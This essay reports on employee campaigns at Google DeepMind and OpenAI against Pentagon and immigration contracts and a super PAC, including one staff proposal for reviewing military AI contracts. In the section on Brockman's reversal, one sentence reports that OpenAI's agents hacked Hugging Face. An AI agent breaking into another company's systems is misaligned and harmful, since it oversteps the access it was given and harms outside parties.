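Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 per cent of its workforce, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 about Google's contracts with military organisations. The letter, which TIME obtained, avoided taking sides in any war, but it linked to reports that Google sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. The signers argued that any involvement with militaries or weapons makers conflicted with the AI Principles, the promise that the Maven campaign had won. They also said they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns.

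They asked those leaders to investigate whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in future. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that the company's terms of service bound cloud customers. Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the three things, according to four people who spoke to TIME.

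The 2018 principles excluded weapons but not military customers, so Google could say it was complying with them while selling general-purpose cloud services to an army. Several workers told TIME that Google had limited insight into what government customers did with those services, which would make its terms hard to enforce.

The signers may also have written to the wrong people. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders secured a promise that its technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes. But Google's Cloud business now sold that technology, and DeepMind had lost much of its independence. One employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more".

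In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance from its principles. It announced the change in *Responsible AI*, a post co-written by Demis Hassabis that also covered the company's annual report and updated safety framework. *Responsible AI* says that Google was "updating" its principles to focus on innovation, responsible development and collaboration, but does not mention that the company was dropping the list of uses it would not pursue.

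Google gave two main reasons. One was that AI had grown from a niche research subject into a general technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards that companies could follow. The other was a "global competition" for leadership in AI. Google argued in the post that democracies should win it and that companies that share their values should work with governments to protect people and support national security.

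The second reason explains why Google stopped ruling out weapons much better than the first, because a company that wants to help democracies defend themselves has an obvious motive to drop a ban on weapons. The first reason could explain why Google no longer needed its own rules on testing or privacy, but the post names no outside standard that rules out weapons. Google still promises to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to weigh benefits against risks. But it does the weighing itself, and employees no longer have a specific prohibition to hold it to.

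Google had been returning to defence work for some time. In December 2022 it won a place on a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The 2018 petition had led to a company policy, which management remained free to change.

### Two letters in 2026

On 6 February 2026, more than 900 Google employees called on the company to end its contracts with US immigration agencies, Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) reported. Immigration officers had recently shot and killed two US citizens in Minneapolis. The signers also wanted Google to disclose the contracts. HR Brew's *Google employees signed a petition opposing the company’s ties to ICE* (2026) reported more than 1,000 signers. A week later the number had passed 1,200.

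Google declined to comment to Bloomberg. Its leaders did not acknowledge the petition to staff either, according to BITM's *Google is censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*, a newsletter article based partly on an interview with an organiser it calls Alex. The petition had also asked for a company meeting on the subject and for protection of vulnerable workers, including contractors and cafeteria staff. BITM reports that Google instead removed critical posts from Memegen, an internal forum, and warned people who posted there about the immigration agencies.

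Alex thought that almost everyone he spoke to wanted Google to cut its ties, but that many were afraid to sign. An organiser mostly talks to sympathetic people, so he may have overestimated the support. Still, if he was even partly right, more people agreed with the petition than signed it.

The second letter reached Pichai on 27 April, while Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed it, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Two-thirds of the signers agreed to be named publicly, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

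The signers wanted Google to refuse all classified work because the Pentagon keeps its classified networks separate from the public internet. Google therefore could not see what users asked the models to do or what they did with the answers. It could write limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons into a contract, but it could not check whether anyone kept to them. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned that October, was among the signers. The Next Web reported her complaint that the main response to workers' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership to sign good contracts.

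Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The letter almost certainly came too late to change anything, since a Pentagon official had confirmed in March that the talks were under way. It kept gathering signatures and had about a thousand by early May, as Nolan reported. The closest Google came to replying was a memo telling staff that it "proudly" worked with the US military. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the new agreement.

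### Why the later petitions achieved less

Several things changed between 2018 and 2026, and because they changed together it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

Employees often blame the job market. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the journalist Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened tech workers' bargaining position and made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher agreed, and Alex described a widespread "sense of job insecurity" after recent layoffs. These are impressions from people involved in the protests, and no figures support them, but they are consistent with the large share of signers who wanted to stay anonymous.

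A weaker job market is a less convincing explanation for what happened at DeepMind. Belfield opens his paper with Hassabis's 2019 remark that there were too few AI researchers to go around and that "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield expected the supply of researchers to grow but wasn't sure whether it would outpace demand. In 2024, TIME still described top machine-learning talent as in high demand, yet that year's letter achieved nothing. Scarce skills may give researchers power, but most of them did not sign, and the letter contained no threat to leave.

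There is better evidence that Google's managers learned to deal with protest. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that in April 2024, after Google dismissed staff who had protested against its work for Israel, Pichai told the remaining staff that "this is a business" and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

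Managers also stopped arguing their case openly. In 2018 Greene defended Maven in front of staff and gave its critics a platform, while signatures kept rising. In 2026, according to the DeepMind researcher, Google never clearly told employees that it was negotiating the classified deal or that it had signed it, and some employees did not know that the April letter existed. This probably helps explain why the letter drew about a quarter as many names as the Maven letter, although Google employed far more people by then. A longer list still might not have succeeded, since the immigration petition had about six times as many signatures as the DeepMind letter of 2024 and got even less of an answer.

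Political pressure made refusal riskier in April 2026. When Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products, and Google's executives could see that they risked the same. But this pressure can't explain the failure of the 2024 letter, and Google had dropped its ban on weapons a year before Anthropic's dispute. Google may well have signed without any threat. Futurism's *Scarlet Letter* predicts that Google would have faced antitrust action and regulatory harassment if it had cancelled its immigration contracts, but this is the magazine's opinion.

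OpenAI's experience suggests that companies could still make some concessions. It signed its own Pentagon deal soon after Anthropic's refusal, then faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI's staff had customers on their side, whereas Google's deal attracted much less public attention, as Nolan notes, so its employees' letter embarrassed the company less.

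The contracts had also grown. Maven was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web, while the Pentagon's budget for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 was $13.4 billion. This is good evidence that refusing military work had become more expensive. But Google withdrew in 2018 from the competition for JEDI, which was worth far more than Maven, though it gave up only a chance of winning in a market that Amazon and Microsoft dominated. Futurism also points out that Google earns most of its money from advertising and could afford to lose a few government agencies as customers.

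Staff demands had grown just as much. In 2018 Google could satisfy staff by letting one small contract expire and publishing rules that still allowed most military work. The April 2026 letter asked it to refuse all classified work, after OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to terms similar to those in Google's Pentagon deal. In its public statement on the deal, Google called itself "part of a broad consortium" of AI laboratories and technology companies, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Even 4,000 signatures might not have been enough to make Google refuse all such work. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan had a smaller goal, hoping staff could use "the little leverage that exists" to make Google's leaders more open about such contracts.

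## Winning over a senior executive: the 2026 campaign over Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had seen Google ignore one large petition and didn't expect another to do better. In early 2026, while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon over classified work, he tried to win the support of one executive whose departure would seriously hurt the company.

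### The demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered it to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for national security work, but its terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these limits, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion. The government had previously used the supply-chain risk label only against foreign companies, as Nolan noted in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026).

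Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, and the courts have reached opposite results. A federal court in California blocked one designation in March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026), and in August ruled largely for the company on free-speech grounds (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked that court to reconsider, and on 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Unless the full court overturns the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

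The dispute also put pressure on Anthropic's competitors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported in February that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the Pentagon's talks with other AI companies. One of them, xAI, had already accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level.

### A coalition of one

After immigration officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved, and his first aim was to end those sales. He ruled out sit-ins, strikes and even a mass resignation because he thought Google's executives knew how to withstand them. He also believed that AI companies depend on a few stars. Google's executives might not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, he thought, but they would care about losing ten people who were hard to replace,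 or perhaps just one.

He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who helped lead the work on its Gemini models and had criticised the immigration agencies in public. On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean to ask how he could help. Dean suggested that he email three chief executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner wrote to them that he had no objection to working with lawful administrations of either party, but that the immigration agencies had gone beyond their legal mandate and were a risk to Google's reputation. None of the three replied. Turner then asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed to meet a few weeks later.

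By late February the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic had made the military contract more urgent. On 26 February Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, urging the industry to "stand strong with Anthropic". The message received more than 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google disliked people organising openly in its large channels, so he noted who had reacted and approached them privately about a petition.

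The petition asked Dean to do "everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed two red lines: using Google's models for surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Turner says about 250 people in DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. The *New York Times* put the number at more than 100, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. The two counts may come from different days, but only the lower one has outside support.

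Many of the signers also opposed warrantless surveillance of people in other countries. They left this out of the demand to improve its chances, but Turner later regretted conceding the point before any negotiation had begun.

On 9 March Anthropic sued. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed an amicus brief, a document that people outside a case give a court to inform its decision. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. Nolan reports that all of them signed in a personal capacity. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised the brief. Turner says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. He also asked Dean to sign, and Dean did.

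Dean was the only Google executive to take a public position, according to Turner. But the brief defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms and didn't commit Google to doing the same. Turner sent Google's lawyers several memos urging the company to file its own brief, arguing that the government could use the same threat against Google next. Microsoft filed one, but Google didn't.

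Turner hoped that Dean would go further and tell Pichai he could not stay at Google if it signed a bad deal. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis had signed it too, and DeepMind had signed as an organisation. Turner thought the pledge effectively committed Dean to leaving a company that supplied such weapons. Several senior employees told Turner that they would take the same stand if Dean went first.

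But the plan didn't depend on them. Turner expected that Pichai could break up a larger group by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million. Relying on one person avoids this problem, but the plan fails if that person declines.

At the lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has not disclosed anything else about the conversation.

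Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought they would, citing the company's government business, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of giving way on smaller matters. He doesn't think it changed anyone's mind. The reassurances may have hurt the campaign more than open disagreement would have, because employees who trust their leaders to refuse a deal have little reason to threaten anything.

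On 1 April Turner sent Hassabis a direct message about a 25-page proposal he had written in his own time. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer until Turner wrote again, when one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said a response would take months. Turner feared that would be too late, because the Pentagon had given AI contractors until 8 July to accept its terms. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and got no reply. He acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason he didn't know about.

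Google signed the contract on 27 April. Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat, and afterwards could no longer bring himself to work. He resigned without another job lined up. In August, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal.

Turner is the only source for much of this story, including the unanswered emails, the private promises to support Dean, the lunch, the managers' reassurances and the policy staff's silence. He chose not to quote other people's private messages, so readers can't check his descriptions of them. Journalists have reported the petition, the amicus brief and the main terms of the contract.

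### The 25-page proposal

Turner expected Pichai to defuse a vague objection with a vague promise. If Dean or Hassabis asked only that Google avoid a bad deal, the company could sign one that merely looked better. So Turner wrote contract language and a procedure for enforcing it. He later published a version for any company that sells AI and cloud services, titled *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It may differ in places from the one he sent to Hassabis.

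The first of its two standards is human control over force. An identifiable person must make an independent judgement about each target, and a system fails if it produces recommendations too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly. Missile defence, logistics and research are exempt.

The second standard forbids untargeted profiling. A government could use the company's AI to analyse a named suspect, but not to search millions of phone or purchase records for people who look suspicious. The ban applies even if the government bought the records legally from a data broker. Analysing any individual in the United States would also require a judge's approval.

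A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against the standards. The chief scientist would appoint four members from AI research, two from the teams that sell to or work with government, and one with outside expertise, for instance in the law of war. The body would advise on contracts but could not block them.

Suppose a sales team brings in a contract to rank military targets. The body has ten working days to review it and can take ten more. If it finds that the contract breaks a standard, it tells the chief scientist, who can go ahead anyway or refer the matter to the chief executive. Whoever decides to go ahead must explain why in writing. The company's yearly report to its AI staff then counts the override and shows which of the two executives made it, but not their reasons.

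Anyone assigned to the project would also be able to ask about its status, and the company could not make anyone keep working on a contract that its leaders had approved against the body's advice. Employees could therefore refuse such work individually, without first organising a petition.

Turner also tried to make the body hard to abolish quietly, because Google had dropped the weapons ban in its 2018 AI Principles with little notice. Management could still dissolve the body, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' warning and disclosing any unresolved findings.

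Turner included other parts of the proposal to win over opponents or to give them something to remove. He meant the two seats for government-facing staff and the short deadlines to reassure Google's cloud division. For the lawyers, he cited a $42 million verdict against a defence contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, which an appeals court upheld in 2026, and argued that a documented review would help protect the company. The proposal would also have let the review body take serious disputes to the company's board if at least six of the body's seven members agreed, or five in cases involving force. Turner expected opponents to object to this power and was prepared to give it up.

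The proposal asked for a modest review body but demanding standards. The published version rejects "all lawful use" as a sufficient test. It also forbids the use of the company's AI for targeting or profiling on isolated networks, where the company cannot monitor it. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the contract. Although the proposed procedures were designed to seem undemanding, accepting the proposal therefore meant being willing to lose the contract.

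### What Google signed

Google's contract is not public, but *The Information* reported its main terms. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) draw on that reporting. The table compares these terms with Turner's published proposal.

| | Turner's proposal | Google's contract, as reported |
|---|---|---|
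| Permitted uses | Lawful uses that also meet the two standards | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | A person must judge each use of force | "Should not be used" for these without "appropriate human oversight" |
| Surveillance | No profiles from bulk data of people not already under investigation | "Should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | The company may adjust them but keeps its monitoring | Google must help adjust them when the government asks |
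| Stopping a use | The company must be able to suspend service within 72 hours | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions |

The words "should not be used for" express only what the parties would prefer. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the phrase has no legal weight, because the use it describes would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. If the contract instead said that the customer "shall not" use Gemini to choose targets without anyone checking them, the Pentagon would breach it by doing so. Google could then demand that the Pentagon stop and, depending on the other terms, end the contract or seek a legal remedy.

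Other parts of the contract weaken the limits further. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person makes a decision after a target is identified and before the order to fire. The veto clause would make it hard for Google to object to a lawful use, even one the contract describes as unwanted.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon has firmer wording, but that may make little difference. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* quotes a clause stating that OpenAI's system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but the clause ties this limit to existing law and regulation, so it may forbid little that wasn't already illegal. A more practical difference is that OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, as Axios reports. A company that controls the filters can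 make a model refuse a request, regardless of how lawyers interpret "should" and "will".

Google defended the deal as ordinary business. A spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company helps government agencies with work such as logistics, cybersecurity and translation. The spokesperson also described API access to Google's commercial models, in which a customer's software sends requests to a model, as a responsible way to support national security. Turner calls this description misleading because he expects that, on a classified network, Google would install the model on servers inside the government's own system and could not see the requests. This is a guess, but it fits the main objection in the letter that more than 600 employees sent to Pichai on the day of the signing.

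### Whether the campaign had any effect

The best evidence that it did comes from a *New York Times* report of 18 March, which Turner quotes. Two people familiar with the talks said some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. A former official said the Google signatures on the amicus brief had added to these worries, and that some in the administration feared the company would back out again. Turner had recruited nearly half of the Google signers, including the most senior one, so he can reasonably claim to have contributed.

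But the Pentagon's wariness didn't produce better terms. Google signed about six weeks later, and its contract was more permissive than OpenAI's. The campaign may have slowed the talks, though nobody has shown that it did. It could even have made the terms worse. If officials feared that Google would give in to its staff again, they had a reason to insist that it give up any veto and agree to adjust its filters. Nobody has reported that this was the reason for those clauses, but any campaign risks worse terms if it makes a company look like an unreliable supplier without persuading it to withdraw.

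It is harder to judge whether Dean could have stopped the deal. Turner thinks he could have, and infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. That inference is weak, because Dean might have pressed Pichai in private and lost. By then, refusing the Pentagon had also become visibly dangerous, and Google could have decided that even keeping Dean was not worth the risk.

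Dean did leave in August, but on good terms, to start a company in which Google is investing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams* (2026). Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell more than 4 per cent on the day of the announcement. The fall somewhat supports Turner's belief that Dean had real bargaining power, although Google also announced that day that Hassabis would step back from running DeepMind.

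### The case for a seat at the table

Hassabis has argued for a different way of influencing a company. Years earlier he had tried and failed to win DeepMind more independence from Google. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind that Turner quotes, he says he then decided to try "leaning into Google rather than leaning out". He argues that rules written years in advance will probably set the wrong limits, and that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis. In his view, someone who has earned the other executives' trust by working successfully with them can help decide safety questions as they come up.

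Hassabis has also defended military work on its merits. In an interview he gave much the same reasons as Google's 2025 post on its revised AI principles, and added that the world had become more dangerous. He said the benefits of any work had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. If he believes this, he may not have wanted to stop the deal, so the absence of stricter terms doesn't show that he lacked influence. Turner's impression is that Hassabis supported the deal.

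Turner replies that a trusted insider faces the same crisis as a board, but with worse incentives. Executives own shares, value their friendships with colleagues and like to think well of the company, and outsiders can't see whether they objected. For Turner, a principle is a commitment people make in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, and a promise to weigh benefits against harms doesn't prevent that. He adds that the Pentagon contract was perhaps the clearest test Gemini would ever face, and the staff who objected got no binding limit. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but thinks the terms were close to the worst he could have imagined.

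One reader of Turner's essay suggested that a company might sign such a contract and then quietly fail to cooperate. Turner replied that Google had little room to do this because it had given up any veto and agreed to adjust its filters. He also doubted that any of its leaders wanted to try.

Hassabis's doubts about boards apply to Turner's proposal too. Google's leaders could have overridden the review body and signed the same contract, and the yearly report would have recorded one override. Turner accepts this and says he wanted to add friction rather than make unethical deals impossible. The amount of friction would depend on how employees responded to the report. But they would at least have learned from the company that its leaders had overruled an internal warning. According to Turner, Google never announced the 2026 deal to its staff.

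## Open argument at work: OpenAI staff and the Leading the Future super PAC

Alex Turner made most of his appeals in private, so Google's executives could leave a message unanswered without many people noticing. A question asked in front of the whole staff is harder to ignore. OpenAI employees put this kind of pressure on their leaders in 2026 over the $50 million that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had promised to the super PAC Leading the Future.

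### Why an open question is hard to avoid

At an all-hands meeting, executives speak to the whole company and take questions. Some companies let staff submit questions beforehand and vote for the ones they want answered, so everyone notices if an executive skips the most popular one. Between meetings, an employee can post a question in a large internal chat channel, where colleagues reply or add an emoji and everyone can see how long executives take to respond. Answering is risky too, because staff can save the answer and quote it back if the company later does something else.

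Adding an emoji takes less courage than signing a petition, so cautious employees may join in sooner.

OpenAI is well suited to open argument because it relies on Slack. Windows Central reports that Calvin French-Owen remembered receiving about ten emails in his whole time there. But Slack messages leak, so executives have to write for journalists as well as staff, and may say less as a result. Open argument also depends on employees feeling safe to disagree under their own names. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal in October 2026 had made former colleagues afraid to speak as openly as before.

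### The pledge and the May meeting

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in backing, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that its two leaders were Josh Vlasto, who had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, who had worked for the Republican Mitt Romney's campaign. The group says it supports federal AI rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

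Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Fearn reports that the super PAC spent about $8.2 million opposing his run for Congress. Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each in 2025. In February 2026 the super PAC told the *New York Times* that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. Stan notes that it had not arrived three months after that deadline.

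In May, the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video portraying China's progress in AI as a threat. The agencies' client was Build American AI, a nonprofit attached to Leading the Future that does not have to name its donors. Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, recounts the episode.

That month, OpenAI employees took their concerns about the super PAC to the global affairs team, which deals with governments. They also complained about some of OpenAI's own lobbying. At a tense meeting, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify how the company and the super PAC were connected, according to an employee who spoke to Transformer.

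### The statement and Brockman's message

OpenAI answered the employees publicly on 1 June. It denied that any outside group spoke for it and wrote that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It described the Brockmans' support as personal and said it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". OpenAI also criticised astroturfing, the practice of faking grassroots support.

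Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said that "we can now show congressional staff this blogpost". Staff now had a written position they could quote to outsiders, and to their executives if the company departed from it.

They had a reason to days later, when Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous X accounts that Lorenz and the watchdog Midas Project had exposed. One account, "John Doomer", posed as a violent opponent of AI. OpenAI had just condemned similar behaviour, and many people in Washington associated Build American AI with OpenAI.

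Staff kept arguing about the super PAC on Slack. Engineers and researchers warned management that the company's ties to the PAC were damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of Lovely's report.

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about the way the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. He had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it", and the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly. The *New York Times* revealed the message on 30 September, so a decision from early summer appeared to have been made in autumn.

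Nothing in OpenAI's statement required Brockman to stop giving, so his decision was a separate result.

A third change concerned an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees had been disappointed that OpenAI supported it. In the following weeks, Transformer reports, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. This was closer to a change in company policy because it affected what OpenAI asked legislators to do, which the June statement did not. Nobody has shown that the staff caused it.

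### Giving money to the other side

Some employees also opposed Brockman with their own money. On 15 July WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up partly to counter Leading the Future. Most of the money came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who gave $200,000. Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each, and Guardrails said that at least three more employees would appear in later filings.

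Cerón Uribe told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores and $28,000 to three candidates, bringing his total to at least $428,000.

Employees who make donations like this are seeking from legislators what they may not be able to get from their managers. The donations also make the disagreement public, because US election filings list each donor's employer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, used these filings to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Sixteen OpenAI employees had given Bores a total of $86,000 directly, and seventeen had given $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a California candidate whose AI safety bill OpenAI's leaders had opposed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and his staff gave to the same side.

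The OpenAI donors could not compete financially. Guardrails had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1 per cent of the $75.8 million that Leading the Future's main super PAC had received. Even Public First, a larger group that had received more than $2 million from employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, spent heavily to support Bores and lost, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported.

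The donors' jobs probably mattered more than their money. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, told Fearn that the people with the best view of the technology were worried about it. She also saw the donations as a sign that OpenAI staff felt free to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

### How close OpenAI was to the super PAC

Staff could reasonably treat the donation as company business if OpenAI had a hand in the super PAC. The evidence on this is mixed.

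Lehane took part in early conversations about the need for such a group, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, and WIRED reported that he "helped set up" Leading the Future. People in AI policy circles believe he chose Vlasto to help lead it, and neither organisation denied this when Transformer asked. The two men had worked together on Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry.

The most damaging evidence came from Nathan Leamer, head of Build American AI. He told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto rather than him.

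OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. The company said Lehane had given advice when others were setting up the super PAC but had no current involvement. A spokesman for Leading the Future said the group and its affiliates had never received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions.

These accounts may be compatible. Leamer also wrote that Leading the Future funded his group, so he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's donation to the super PAC. That would make OpenAI's denial accurate, but it would also mean that a senior figure in the network thought of the company president's money as the company's own. Outsiders can't trace the funding to find out, because Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors.

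The super PAC later moved towards OpenAI's position and away from that of its largest backer. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI had done so and the bill had passed. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who wrote it. Another group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders had given Leading the Future $50 million, opposed both measures. Leading the Future may have been following OpenAI, or just adapting to laws it had failed to stop.

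Some evidence supports OpenAI's version. Gizmodo found that only a handful of OpenAI executives had made political donations in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars, so Brockman's gift was not part of a wider pattern of executive giving. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon said that the super PAC and the global affairs team held opposite views on some issues.

Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely said "OpenAI wants" and then described what Leading the Future wanted, even though the two were legally separate. Brockman had encouraged the confusion by telling WIRED in February that his political donations served OpenAI's mission.

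Lovely, a persistent critic of the company, is harsher in *Obsolete*. He thinks OpenAI's leaders want the benefits of an aggressive super PAC and use the company's separation from it to reassure their researchers, who are scarce and could leave. If he is right, the June statement was an easy way to calm the staff. His view doesn't explain why Brockman then stopped giving, unless the statement failed to calm them.

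### What led Brockman to stop

Several events that seem to explain the reversal happened after it. The press reported the employees' donations in July, a month after Brockman's message. That same month, OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, which made AI safety a much bigger public issue. Yildirim reports that in September, more than a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party in an open letter to refuse Leading the Future's money. These events may have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind again.

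His own doubts may have begun before the May meeting with Lehane. He had already missed the March payment date, and in an interview that month he said he did not agree with all of the group's spending. But the payment could have been late for other reasons, and he could object to some of the spending without withdrawing from the group.

Press coverage also came early enough to have had an effect, which is hard to separate from the effect of the staff's complaints. Journalists and watchdogs uncovered the influencer deals and fake accounts, and employees could then ask their leaders about them. When Brockman wrote that the super PAC kept "reflecting on the company", he could have meant either the headlines or the questions they prompted at work.

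A consumer boycott is a weaker explanation. The organisers of QuitGPT said that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), but the campaign's own count of pledges does not show how many people cancelled. The campaign was also angry about the $25 million that Brockman had given to MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Donald Trump, and withholding money from a different group would not undo that donation.

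The risk of losing researchers to Anthropic is more plausible. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that employees at the two companies have "talent that's hard to replace" and may agree about safety. A researcher who disliked Brockman's politics could move to a competitor whose chief executive had given $1 million to the other side. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many would have left, but even a small risk could have met the bargaining condition, because the company gave up almost nothing by conceding and Brockman saved $25 million.

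Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a victory. The clearest evidence for the staff's influence is Brockman's explanation that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He was writing to the staff, so he had reason to sound sympathetic. But he told them first, and privately, which would be odd if he had mainly wanted to satisfy customers or the press. The payment was already late, and pressure from staff probably led him to cancel it.

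### What stayed the same

OpenAI did not limit what its executives may give to political groups. It said in its statement that all employees are free to donate, which protected both Cerón Uribe and Brockman. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational risk when an executive's donations overlap with the company's interests. The statement does not provide for such a review. Under it, OpenAI can also start making political donations itself, as long as it is open about them.

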